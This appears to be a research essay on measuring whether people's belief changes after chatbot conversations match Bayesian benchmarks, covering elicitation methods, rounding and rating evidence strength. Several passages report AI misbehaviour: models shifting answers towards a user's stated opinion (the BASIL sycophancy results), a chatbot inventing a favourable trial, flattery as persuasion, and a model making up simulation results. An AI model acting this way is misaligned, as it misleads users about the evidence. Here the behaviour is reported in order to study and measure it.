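Kovach and colleagues took this finding into account in their experiment with photographs of faces. They used the binarized rule but told participants only that honest reports would maximize their chance of the bonus, and offered the details afterwards. Their slider had no preset value for participants to drift back to. Even so, paying for accuracy may not be worthwhile in an online study. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule took participants more time and effort than a plain question with no payment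 for accuracy, and led to larger errors.

Scoring rules also assume that the person has no other stake in which answer is true, as *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) stresses and Hossain and Okui acknowledge. This is safe for coloured urns, but not for subjects on which people hope or fear that they will be persuaded. Suppose a man has put his savings into the company that makes the supplement, so the prize would be worth twice as much to him if the supplement failed. Under the binarized rule, his best report halves his true odds that the supplement works, so he would report a belief of 50% as 33%. This halving happens both before and after the conversation, so it cancels out of his implied likelihood ratio, unless the chatbot persuades him to sell his shares halfway through.

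Paying participants for accuracy also requires a known answer. Kovach and colleagues knew the age of each person in their photographs, but researchers have no such answer for a claim that experts still dispute. Many of the claims that people discuss with chatbots lack a known answer, so researchers can only ask clear questions and hope that participants answer honestly.

### Asking the same question twice

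Many survey experiments measure opinion only after the treatment and compare groups. That is enough to estimate an average effect, but the benchmark needs each person's own prior, so the researcher has to ask beforehand too. People may then anchor on their first answer, either to seem consistent or because repeating it is easier than thinking again.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, argued that political scientists worried too much about bias from repeated measurement, which they found makes estimates more precise without biasing them. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* later compared different designs of six classic experiments with 13,163 US adults. Treatment effects were consistently smaller under repeated measurement, but the average difference was small. In a Bayesian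 analysis, this shrinkage would look like under-updating.

People's reports can also change when nobody has tried to persuade them. Someone who means 10% might report 5% by mistake, then 10% the second time. The implied likelihood ratio is 2.1, which would correspond to evidence about as strong as the sleep trial. Extreme first answers are especially likely to include such mistakes, so on average they drift back towards the middle. To measure this drift, a researcher can ask a control group to give a probability, talk with the chatbot for the same length of time about something unrelated, and give a probability again. The researcher can then subtract the control group's average change in log odds from that of the persuaded group, preferably among people with similar priors.

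However, this control group doesn't reveal anchoring. If people cling to their first answers, the control group will show no change, so subtracting its change won't correct for the anchoring. To detect it, researchers need another group that has the persuasive conversation but reports its beliefs only afterwards. If researchers assign people to groups at random, and those who answered once end up further from the control group than those who answered twice, answering beforehand probably made people shift their answers less.

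### How firmly a person holds a prior

Two people can report the same prior even though the same evidence should move them by different amounts. Someone who has already read about the sleep trial and someone who has never heard of it might both put the supplement's chances of working at 30%. When the chatbot mentions the trial, only the person who hadn't heard of it should update, because the other has already taken it into account.

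The problem is clearest for beliefs about a rate, such as how often an AI answers correctly. Suppose two users both think its next answer has a 70% chance of being right, but the first has watched it answer a hundred questions and the second is guessing. A wrong answer should barely change the first user's estimate but noticeably change the second's.

The Beta–Bernoulli model captures this difference with one extra number. It assumes that each answer is right with some fixed but unknown probability, and it describes the person's opinion about that probability with a beta distribution. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, which work like right and wrong answers that the person has already seen. The prior is b₀ = α/(α + β), and its strength is n₀ = α + β. After c right answers and w wrong ones,

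posterior = (n₀b₀ + c) / (n₀ + c + w)

In the earlier example, one right answer raised a belief from 70% to 73%. That belief had a strength of 9, so one wrong answer would have lowered it to 63%. With a strength of 99, the results would be 70.3% and 69.3%. The gap between the two possible posteriors is always 1/(n₀ + 1), where n₀ is the strength, so the strength can be calculated from a person's answers to the two counterfactual questions, about one right answer and one wrong one. For example, a gap of 10 percentage points gives a strength of 9.

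The participant's two estimates must also fit their prior. Someone with a prior of 70% expects a right answer 70% of the time, so a wrong answer should move their estimate more than twice as far as a right one. A participant who says 75% after a right answer and 65% after a wrong one has given a gap of 10 points, but no beta distribution with a mean of 70% yields those estimates, because they move equally far in both directions.

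Researchers can also ask for the whole distribution directly. Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller compared five ways of doing so in online surveys. Healy suggests dividing the possible values into ranges and asking for the probability of each.

### Half the Bayesian rate

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju asked 240 US adults the counterfactual questions. Each participant did ten trials of each of three tasks, for 7,200 trials in all. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time at detecting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. On each trial, before learning whether the AI was right, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer.

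People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under the Beta–Bernoulli model. The slope, which would be 1 for a Bayesian, was 0.52 across the 3,430 updates whose counterfactual answers passed the strictest checks, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser rules that kept more of the data. Laboratory experiments have long found similarly cautious updating. Participants' reported beliefs were also related to their behavior, since those who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer for them.

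The benchmark depends on people's predictions about themselves. On the first trial of a task, the Bayesian change is the change that the participant predicted when answering the counterfactual questions. A slope of one half may therefore mean that people were slow to learn, or that they had overestimated how much a single answer would affect them.

Biswas and colleagues also found that beliefs carried over between tasks. A participant who finished one task 10 points more confident in the AI than another participant tended to start the next task about 3 points more confident. They count this as irrational because they think priors should reset when the task changes. That seems too strict, because the same AI did all three tasks and its record on one is some evidence about the others. The association also nearly disappeared when they compared participants only with themselves, so it may come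 largely from some people being more optimistic about AI in general.

These beliefs were about the AI's accuracy, not any claim it argued for, and the feedback after every trial made the evidence unusually clear. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people change their beliefs half as much as they should when a chatbot argues with them.

### Reports that never moved

A slope of one half suggests a person who makes every change at half size. But when the same three researchers reanalyzed the data in *The Belief Update Gate*, they found that the report didn't change at all in 67.3% of trials and changed by less than five points in 76.4%. The slope depended heavily on whether they included these trials.

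| Reports included | Slope |
|---|---|
| All those with a usable benchmark | 0.49 |
| Leaving out sequences that "no change" described best | 0.68 |
| Only sequences with at least two changes | 0.72 |
| Only reports that changed | 0.95 |

The last row includes only reports that changed, so the researchers warn against concluding from it that people update almost perfectly whenever they update at all. Suppose the evidence always warrants a change of 10 points, everyone's real belief changes by only 5, and everyone rounds their answer to the nearest 10. If people's starting beliefs are spread evenly along the scale, half of them cross a rounding boundary and report a change of 10, and the other half report no change. The overall slope is 0.5 and the slope among changed reports is 1, although every person under-updated by half. A population in which half the people are perfect Bayesians and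 the rest ignore the evidence would give the same two slopes.

In the reanalysis, participants were more likely to change their reports when the AI's performance was further from what they expected, so they weren't moving the slider at random. Participants who never changed a report still had something to learn. The AI surprised them about as much as it surprised everyone else, and at the end of a task their beliefs were off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for other participants. They may have stopped paying attention, or their beliefs may have changed by amounts they didn't think worth reporting.

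The benchmark often requires only small changes in belief. Someone at 70% with a prior strength of 10 should rise by only 2 points if the AI is right on the fifth trial, and a participant who answers in multiples of five will probably report no change. It would make sense for a study of conversations to report the share of people whose answers didn't change separately from the average change, and to ask some of them whether they had become slightly more or less confident.

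### Rounding and answers near 0 or 100

Rounding distorts answers more on the log-odds scale than on the probability scale, and the distortion grows as answers approach 0% or 100%. The table shows which beliefs an answer could represent if the participant rounds to the nearest five percentage points.

| Answer | Beliefs it could stand for | Log odds of those beliefs | Width in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
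| 50 | 47.5% to 52.5% | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 1.24 to 1.55 | 0.31 |
| 95 | 92.5% to 97.5% | 2.51 to 3.66 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 97.5% to 100% | 3.66 to infinity | Infinite |

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 warrants a change of 0.69 in log-odds, which is less than the uncertainty in a single answer of 95. Two participants might both respond perfectly to such evidence but round their answers to the nearest 5. One moves from 93% to just over 96% and reports 95 both times, so her implied likelihood ratio is 1 and she seems to have ignored the evidence. The other moves from 96% to 98% and reports 95 and then 100, so his implied likelihood ratio is infinite.

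Researchers often avoid infinite values by replacing 100 with a slightly smaller number, but the choice of number can determine the result. For someone who reports 95 and then 100, the implied likelihood ratio is 5.2 if 100 is replaced with 99, 10.5 with 99.5, and 53 with 99.9. A few such participants can dominate an average, and they may not be rare. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, 14.1% of priors were between 96% and 100%.

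Treating each answer as a range is safer than treating it as exact. If the participant rounds to the nearest five, a report of 95 stands for odds between about 12 and 39, and a report of 100 stands for odds of at least 39. The likelihood ratio implied by a move from 95 to 100 could then be anything from 1 upwards, so the move is no evidence of over-updating when the warranted ratio is 2. The researcher can also give the gap between the reported and warranted posteriors in percentage points, which stays finite even when the participant reports 100. A prior of 95% and a ratio of 2 warrant a posterior of 97.4%, only 2.6 points below the reported 100.

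Better questions can prevent some rounding errors. Researchers can use a pilot survey to find claims that most people initially rate between about 10% and 90% likely, where rounding matters less. For people who are nearly certain, they can add a follow-up question with answers such as "1 in 100", "1 in 1,000" and "impossible", which a slider with whole percentages does not fully distinguish.

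## Measuring the strength of the evidence in a conversation

Knowing a participant's exact prior and posterior doesn't give us the likelihood ratio of the evidence in the conversation, and the transcript doesn't include it. Suppose a chatbot tells a participant that a trial of the supplement went well, that a sleep researcher recommends it, and that millions of people take it, and also praises her questions as unusually perceptive. Someone has to judge how much more probable each remark would be if the supplement worked than if it didn't. There are four main ways to estimate these likelihood ratios.

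| Who supplies the likelihoods | Procedure | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenter | Show messages with a known error rate | The ratio is right by design | The messages are unlike conversation |
| The participant | Ask how probable each message would be if the claim were true, and if it were false | Takes account of what she knows and whom she trusts | She may misunderstand the questions or answer to justify her posterior |
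| Experts or other people | Have them read the transcript and answer the same questions | Works on ordinary text | Raters disagree, and they favour arguments for their own side |
| A language model | Give it the transcript and the questions | Cheap enough for every message | Ratings can be consistently too extreme |

### Evidence planted by the experimenter

The most sophisticated Democrats and Republicans disagree the most, and a popular explanation is that clever people are better at interpreting evidence to suit their party. In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tested this explanation with two experiments, the first of which used evidence of known strength.

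Their 501 US participants rated 16 political statements on a slider from "certainly false" to "certainly true". Half of the statements would please Democrats if true and half would please Republicans, and each half contained equal numbers of true and false statements. After each rating, the participant saw a signal, the word TRUE or FALSE, which was correct with probability 2/3. Participants had to answer questions about this rate correctly before they could start, and they saw a reminder of it with every signal. After all 16 statements, they rated each one again.

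The signal TRUE has a probability of 2/3 if the statement is true and 1/3 if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 2. The ratio for FALSE is 1/2. Someone who thinks the statement is 60% likely to be true and then sees TRUE should move to 75%. If she reports 80%, she has moved five percentage points too far. These ratios are the same whichever party a statement favours, so the benchmark has no political bias of its own.

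The researchers measured analytic thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have an obvious but wrong answer. People with higher scores ended up closer to the benchmark, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.20 between score and average distance from the benchmark. When they measured distance as a ratio of the two posteriors, the correlation was only −0.06 and could have been due to chance.

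High scorers also moved further than low scorers after signals that favoured their party, and less far after signals that didn't. Low scorers moved too far after unwelcome signals and not far enough after welcome ones, and high scorers were mostly just closer to the benchmark. Without the benchmark, this difference would look like the predicted political bias. Tappin and colleagues suspect that low scorers' answers varied more from one rating to the next, since they more often moved in the opposite direction to the signal. In a control study with the signals hidden, test scores no longer predicted closeness to the benchmark, so drift between the two ratings can't explain the whole result.

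The political statements did not cover the most entrenched disputes, such as gun control, where bias may be stronger. A more basic limitation is that a one-word signal gives people very little to misread, resent or be charmed by. The researchers acknowledge that verbal arguments don't fit easily into their design.

A planted signal could still be useful within a conversation. A researcher could program a chatbot to give every participant the result of a test of the supplement, explain that the test is right two times in three, and compliment a random half of the participants. The test result would have a likelihood ratio of 2 in both groups. The rest of the conversation would have to be scripted, because an improvised argument would add evidence of unknown strength.

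### The participant's own likelihoods

In Tappin and colleagues' second experiment, the 1,004 new participants knew only that the signals were right at some fixed rate above 50%. After each signal, they estimated that rate on a slider from 51% to 99%, and the researchers used the estimate to calculate a Bayesian posterior for each person and statement. For example, someone with a prior of 70% who sees TRUE should move to about 90% if she thinks the signals are 80% accurate, but only to about 74% if she thinks they are 55% accurate.

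This is a coherence benchmark, whereas the first experiment fixed the likelihoods from outside. People who scored higher on the puzzles again came closer to the benchmark, with a correlation of −0.18. Unlike in the first experiment, however, the average posterior fell well short of the benchmark, because people said the signals were more accurate than their changes of mind implied. The instructions also differed between the experiments, so the change of benchmark may not be the only reason the results differed. Still, the comparison shows why researchers who report "under-updating" have to specify whose likelihoods they used.

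One number was enough for each signal because TRUE and FALSE were equally accurate. An argument needs two, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false, and people can easily answer the wrong question. A participant asked how probable a favourable trial would be if the supplement worked may instead say how probable it is that the supplement works, given the trial. Suppose the trial has correctly raised her belief that the supplement works from 30% to 46%. If she reverses both questions, she will answer 46% (that it works) and 54% (that it doesn't). The ratio of these answers is 0.86, so the researcher would conclude that she treated the favourable trial as evidence against the supplement.

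The order of the questions also matters. A participant who has already reported a posterior may choose likelihoods that justify it, and some pair of likelihoods will justify almost any posterior. Asking for the likelihoods first avoids this but makes her think harder about the argument than she otherwise would. Researchers could randomly assign half of the participants to each order and see whether the likelihoods or the posteriors differ.

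The description should specify a kind of evidence rather than an exact message. Any particular paragraph from a chatbot is extremely improbable whether or not the claim is true, and nobody can meaningfully compare two such tiny probabilities. It is easier to judge how probable "a trial with 200 people finds a benefit" is in each case. But the chatbot's choice to mention that trial and leave out others is also part of the evidence, so the description has to include how it chose.

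The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have used Bayes' rule to explain why everyday arguments of the same form can differ greatly in strength. One of their examples is the argument from ignorance, in which someone concludes that a thing is safe because nobody has shown that it is harmful. Suppose large trials of a supplement would miss a real harm 20% of the time and report a nonexistent harm 5% of the time. The probability that no trial has found any harm is then 0.95 if the supplement is safe and 0.20 if it isn't, a ratio of 4.75. If the only trial was small and would miss a real harm 90% of the time, with the same 5% rate of false alarms, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Hearing "No trial has found any harm" should move a person's confidence that the supplement is safe from 50% to 83% in the first case and to 51% in the second.

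Unlike a question such as "How convincing was that argument?", two likelihood questions can distinguish these cases, because the answers show what the participant believes about the trials. If she thinks that even a small trial would almost certainly have found any harm, her mistake is about medical research, and she may have reasoned well from that belief.

The same approach works for testimony. The participant can estimate how often a particular source would endorse a claim if it were true, and how often if it were false. These estimates account for both the source's expertise and its bias.

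### Ratings by experts and other people

Someone who didn't take part in the conversation can read the transcript without having a posterior to defend or having been flattered. Groups of people also seem able to judge consistently how probable one event makes another. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people for judgments such as how likely traffic is to be worse than usual after an accident on the highway. These judgments resemble likelihoods because people are judging how probable an effect is given its cause. At least 25 people rated each of 210 such inferences on a scale from 0 to 100. When new groups of 30 people rated 30 of the inferences, the correlation between the old and new averages was 0.97 or higher.

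Individual raters agreed much less. They tended to agree about effects that were very likely or very unlikely, but Kamath and colleagues found no item that people closely agreed was moderately likely. This is a problem because evidence of ordinary strength often has likelihoods near the middle of the scale, such as the 0.6 and 0.3 in the sleep trial. A rater who is off by 0.1 on each, in opposite directions, could say 0.5 and 0.4 or 0.7 and 0.2. The ratio would then be 1.25 or 3.5, and the warranted posterior for someone with a prior of 30% would be 35% or 60%.

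A researcher therefore needs a panel of raters and should average the logarithms of their ratios. If one rater gives a ratio of 8 and another gives 1/8, their judgments are equally strong in opposite directions. The average log ratio is 0, which corresponds to a ratio of 1, or no evidence either way. The ordinary average of 8 and 1/8 is about 4, which would wrongly indicate fairly strong evidence for the claim.

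Averaging doesn't remove a bias that most of the panel shares. Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, had 124 students read and rate short arguments about issues such as animal testing and the death penalty. The more strongly students supported a position, the higher they rated arguments for it and the lower they rated arguments against it. A panel of mostly supplement users would probably overrate the case for this one. Recruiting people with a range of priors and checking whether the ratings depend on those priors would be safer.

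How people rate an argument can also be a poor guide to how much it changes their beliefs. The students' opinions still shifted, on average, towards whichever side's arguments they had read, even when these went against their prior view. Tappin and colleagues describe a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee were especially critical of research linking coffee to a disease in women, but still shifted their estimates of their own risk substantially towards its findings.

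Experts should know more about how often trials mislead, but they may also use information the participant didn't have. An expert who knows that a trial was later withdrawn may give it a likelihood ratio of 1, even though the participant couldn't have known this. The researcher has to tell raters what the participant knew, and should hide the participant's posterior so that raters don't judge an argument's strength by how much it changed the participant's mind.

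Raters may also read the chatbot's message differently from the person who received it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports a noticeable gap between the position an AI took and the position participants thought it had taken. If a participant read a cautious answer as an endorsement, she may have responded sensibly to something the chatbot didn't say. Asking her to summarize the chatbot's main arguments afterwards would at least reveal such misunderstandings.

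### BASIL: a benchmark built from a model's own answers

*BASIL* applies the participant's-own-likelihoods method to language models. For a possible outcome X and a piece of evidence E, the researchers ask a model for five probabilities:

1. the prior, P(X)
2. the probability of the evidence, P(E)
3. the posterior, P(X given E)
4. the likelihood if X is true, P(E given X)
5. the likelihood if X is false, P(E given not X).

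In one task, X is the claim that a conversation between Wikipedia editors will end in a personal attack, and E is an event that would make an attack more likely. The other tasks are about whether an action is moral and whether people would find it socially acceptable. Since the benchmark comes from the model's own answers, nobody needs to know the correct moral judgment.

The researchers then use Bayes' rule to derive the posterior that the model should have given:

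derived posterior = P(E given X) × P(X) ÷ [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

For the sleep trial, this gives 0.18/0.39, the same 0.46 as before. The formula's denominator is the probability of the evidence, so the researchers don't need the model's own answer to the second question, but they could use it as a further check on coherence.

They ask for the posterior under three conditions. In the abstract condition, the question includes nobody's opinion. In the third-party condition, a named person believes that X will happen because of E. In the user condition, the question is worded with "I believe" instead. Suppose a model answers 0.50, 0.55 and 0.65, respectively. The descriptive metric is the change in log odds, which is 0.20 from the abstract to the third-party condition and 0.42 from the third-party to the user condition. The 0.42 is the best measure of sycophancy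 because only the identity of the believer has changed.

The normative metric is the change in error. The three answers differ from the derived posterior of 0.46 by 0.04, 0.09 and 0.19, so attributing the opinion to the user raises the error by 0.10, from 0.09 to 0.19. For many questions, the researchers square the errors, average them and take the square root, then compare conditions.

All six models in the main comparison moved further towards an opinion when it came from the user than when it came from a third party. The table gives the average changes in log odds when the researchers asked each question once.

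| Model | Third party's opinion, compared with no opinion | User's opinion, compared with third party's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Most of GPT-4o mini's shift would have happened whoever held the opinion, but without the third-party condition the model would look fairly sycophantic. The size of these effects depends on the method. When the researchers sampled five answers to each question, the user effect for the smallest Llama model fell from 1.16 to 0.35. They also trained that model to prefer answers closer to its derived posteriors. This reduced its total shift towards the user from 1.16 to 0.70, measured from the abstract condition with one answer per question.

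For GPT-4o mini, stating the user's opinion raised the error by 0.10 where the model had over-updated and lowered it by 0.10 where it had under-updated, so the overall change was close to zero. But the researchers sorted the cases by whether the original answer was already too high and the user's opinion had pushed it higher. An answer that is too high must get worse when it rises, so only the size of the increase in error is a finding. The derived posterior also ignores the user's opinion, so if the user knows something relevant, a model that sensibly takes the opinion into account will still have a larger error.

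The abstract question also includes E as an assumption, while the other two include only the statement that somebody believes X because E happens. A model might reasonably treat that person's account of E as uncertain, so comparing the third-party and user conditions is more trustworthy than comparing either one with the abstract condition.

People could answer the same five questions, but they would remember their earlier answers and could adjust their posterior to match their likelihoods. A researcher can prevent this with a model by asking each question in a new chat. The nearest equivalent with people is to ask different random groups different questions, which tests whether the groups' average answers are coherent with each other but gives little evidence about any one person.

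The comparison between conditions probably transfers better. Researchers could randomly assign people to two groups, have a chatbot give both the same argument, and add compliments for one group. If the compliments carry no information about the claim, the difference between the groups' average posterior log odds measures the compliments' effect, and researchers don't have to judge how strong the argument was. This difference is an average excess, so it can't identify which participants the compliments influenced. The *BASIL* results cover only models' responses to users, so they don't show how people respond to chatbots.

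The strength of a chatbot's agreement as evidence depends on how often it agrees with correct claims and how often it agrees with incorrect ones. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90% of its users' correct claims and 80% of their incorrect ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, which should raise a user's confidence in a claim from 70% to about 72%. A user who treats the agreement as an independent expert opinion will raise their confidence too much.

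### Language models as raters

A study of open conversations could produce tens of thousands of messages, too many for a panel of toxicologists to rate. A language model could rate them all if the researcher asks it the right question. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) gave models a transcript and the person's initial rating and asked them to predict the person's final rating. These predictions measure how much the person is expected to move. A model that understands people well should predict that flattery will change a person's mind, even though the flattery warrants no change.

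Rating evidence requires a model to estimate likelihoods, which is a different skill from applying Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether models could apply the rule in an invented world with eight classes of protein. Models received a prior and a full description of how often each class produces each experimental result, then had to give the posterior. Those that answered immediately made large errors within a few experiments. Modern models that reasoned first came very close to the exact answer, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. When the calculation required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the results, but it did well once it could run code.

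These results are of limited use for the benchmark, because a researcher who has the likelihoods can do the calculation in a spreadsheet. Nobody tells the model how often chatbots mention favourable trials of ineffective supplements.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities were consistent with each other. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the answers usually broke the basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. A rater should therefore give both likelihoods in the same chat. The two numbers are then more likely to reflect one reading of the argument, though both could still be wrong.

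*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared models' belief updates with the updates their own likelihoods warranted. It tested models that had not been trained as chatbots, using the probabilities they assigned to pieces of text. The actual and warranted updates were correlated, more strongly in larger models. For the largest Qwen model, with about 15 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.74, but its updates were on average only about half as large as its own likelihood ratios warranted. A correlation doesn't reveal this shortfall, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would have a correlation of 1.

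A rater used as an outside benchmark also has to be right about the world. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this with real biological data in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Each hypothesis was about an experiment whose result the researchers knew, such as whether a drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. A model read up to 16 results from related experiments, one at a time, and after each gave a new probability that the hypothesis was true. The change in log odds measures how much weight the model gave that result.

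The researchers then checked whether hypotheses turned out to be true as often as those changes implied. They summarized the result as a slope, where 1 means that the model sized its updates correctly and anything lower means that it overreacted. Every model overreacted. An open Qwen model that answered immediately had a slope of 0.13, so a result that it treated as having a likelihood ratio of 10 should have changed the odds by a factor of only about 1.35. The best model, a specially trained version of Qwen, had a slope of 0.89, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between these two.

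This result is compatible with the earlier finding that models update too little, because the two studies used different standards. A model whose likelihood ratios are far too extreme can update less than those ratios imply and still update more than the facts justify.

A rater that overstates the strength of evidence would bias the benchmark in favour of manipulation. Suppose an argument has a true ratio of 2, and a model with a slope of 0.5 rates it at 4. For a person with a prior of 30%, the benchmark would calculate a warranted posterior of 63% instead of 46%. Someone who correctly reports 46% would appear to have under-updated, while someone whom flattery has pushed to 63% would appear perfectly rational.

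Shrinking every log ratio by the measured slope would correct the ratings only on average, so the model may still rank individual pieces of evidence wrongly. Igoe and colleagues found that models gave too little weight to results from different drugs that work by the same mechanism. Most of them also gave too much weight to broad summaries only indirectly related to the hypothesis. When the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it still used the probability scale well but lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. A slope measured in cancer biology may be a poor guide to ratings of sleep supplements or political claims.

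Source quality is another weak point. According to *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models generally became more confident when the evidence was more recent or came from an experiment. But by one measure, GPT-4o's confidence did not properly reflect how credible the source or how specific the evidence was. Both matter when a chatbot says that "studies show" something.

Kamath and colleagues found that the eight reasoning models they tested rarely gave probabilities near the middle of the scale, where people's answers varied most. Repeated answers from a model also varied less than answers from different people. Thirty answers from one model therefore can't replace a panel of 30 people, because their close agreement would make the result look more certain than it is.

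The chatbot that held the conversation shouldn't rate it. In *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), models judged who was at fault in a social conflict as the details emerged. They favoured the user more when they took part in a simulated conversation than when they only read the same details. Rating long transcripts is also risky, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates became less Bayesian as interactions went on. A separate model that rates short passages in random order should avoid some of these problems. Researchers can estimate the remaining error by planting messages with known ratios among the passages and having people rate a sample of the rest.

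### Two arguments that rest on one study

Rating arguments one at a time leaves the problem of how to combine the ratings. Suppose a chatbot describes two news articles about favourable trials, and each has a likelihood ratio of 2 on its own. If the articles describe independent trials, the combined ratio is 4, and a participant with a prior of 0.30 should move to 0.63. If both describe the same trial, the second adds nothing, and she should move only to 0.46. If she reports 0.60, she has under-updated in the first case and over-updated in the second.

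Some cases fall in between. Given that she has already read the first article, the correct ratio for the second is the probability of reading it if the supplement works, divided by the probability if it doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both articles describe the same trial, in which case the second was bound to be favourable too. The probability of reading it is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 if the supplement works, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it doesn't. The second article's ratio is about 1.23, and the combined ratio is about 2.46.

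| Chance that both articles describe one trial | Combined ratio | Warranted posterior | Log odds of a report of 0.60, minus warranted log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 0.63 | −0.13 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 0.51 | +0.35 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.46 | +0.56 |

The report of 0.60 is right if the chance is about 9%, so a researcher needs a fairly precise idea of how much the two articles overlap before calling it over-updating. Whether the participant over-updated also depends on what she could tell. If the chatbot presented one trial as two, she may have had good reason to treat them as separate, and the coherence benchmark would use her own estimate of the overlap.

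The error grows with the number of arguments. Hornikx, Harris and Boekema (2018) asked how many laypeople it takes to counter one expert, and Bayes' rule gives an answer if the opinions are independent. Suppose the expert's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 6 and each layperson is right 55% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.22. Nine laypeople who disagree with the expert are then enough to cancel out the expert's opinion. But if all nine are repeating the same online post, they count as one layperson, and the expert's opinion should still far outweigh theirs. Chatbots can produce a long list of supporting points in seconds, and many of those points may come from one source.

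Arguments can also be stronger together than apart. "The study compared the supplement with a placebo" is not by itself evidence that the supplement works, because researchers also test useless treatments against placebos. But if the study was favourable, the placebo comparison rules out the possibility that people slept better only because they expected to. A rater who scored each sentence separately would give the one about the placebo a ratio of 1 and miss its contribution.

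The practical remedy is to give raters the underlying sources and ask them to judge each argument as if the participant had already heard the earlier ones. It isn't clear that language models can do this reliably. Igoe and colleagues gave models one supporting and one opposing result together, and compared the combined effect with the sum of the separate effects. For the Qwen model that answered immediately, the two differed by the equivalent of a likelihood ratio of nearly 6. Some of this gap could be legitimate, because separate effects should add up only when the results are independent. But the gap was less than a ratio of 1.26 for the specially trained models that stated their probabilities in words, which suggests that most of the Qwen model's gap was error.

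### Empty remarks and false claims

Much of what a chatbot says is not evidence for or against the claim. Summaries, repetitions and compliments generally have a likelihood ratio of 1. So does a confident tone, unless the chatbot tends to sound more confident when it is right. A story about one person who slept better after taking the supplement has a ratio only slightly above 1, since some people will sleep better in any given week whatever they take.

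Raters may be reluctant to rate a remark as having no value as evidence, and small errors compound. If a rater gives each of 20 such remarks a ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio is 6.7, enough to raise a person's confidence from 30% to 74%. A long, pleasant and uninformative conversation would then appear to justify a large change of mind. Researchers can prevent this by having raters first remove everything the chatbot would have said anyway, then judge the remaining arguments as a group.

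Ratios are harder to assign to false claims. Suppose the chatbot invented the favourable trial and the participant doesn't know this. She has learned that the chatbot described a favourable trial, so her warranted posterior depends on how often it would do so if the supplement worked and how often if it didn't. The ratio may therefore differ from 1, even though a trial that never took place is no evidence of anything.

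Suppose the chatbot invents a favourable trial 20% of the time, whether or not the supplement works, and otherwise accurately reports the result of a real one. The probability that it describes a favourable trial is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.68 if the supplement works, and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44 if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.55, so someone who knows these probabilities should raise her belief that the supplement works from 30% to about 40%. She should do this whether the trial is real or invented, because she can't tell which it is.

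A study should therefore calculate two warranted posteriors, one from what the participant could have known and one from the checked facts. If the trial was invented, a participant who moves from 30% to 40% matches the first posterior and exceeds the second by 0.44 in log odds, which means she reasoned soundly but the chatbot misled her. If she moves to 70%, she exceeds both posteriors, and the invented trial can explain only part of the change.

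## How people ordinarily respond to weak and strong evidence

Even if a researcher has measured everything correctly and finds that a participant's belief changed more than the evidence warranted, the chatbot may not be the cause. People also misjudge evidence that comes from a deck of cards, so the researcher has to know how people ordinarily respond to evidence of that strength before attributing the excess to the chatbot.

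### Grether's rule

Economists usually describe errors in updating with a formula that David Grether introduced in 1980. It puts a separate weight on each part of Bayes' rule:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Under Bayes' rule, both weights are 1. (The quasi-Bayesian model that Kovach and colleagues fitted to their photograph data adds a constant to this formula.) The table shows the effect of other weights on someone who starts at 30% and hears about the favourable sleep trial, which has a likelihood ratio of 2.

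| Weights | Meaning | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | Bayes' rule | 46% |
| a = 1, b = 0 | Ignores the evidence | 30% |
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | Gives the evidence half its proper weight | 38% |
| a = 1, b = 2 | Gives the evidence twice its proper weight | 63% |
| a = 0, b = 1 | Ignores the prior | 67% |
| a = 0.5, b = 1 | Gives the prior half its proper weight | 57% |
| a = 1.5, b = 1 | Gives the prior too much weight | 36% |

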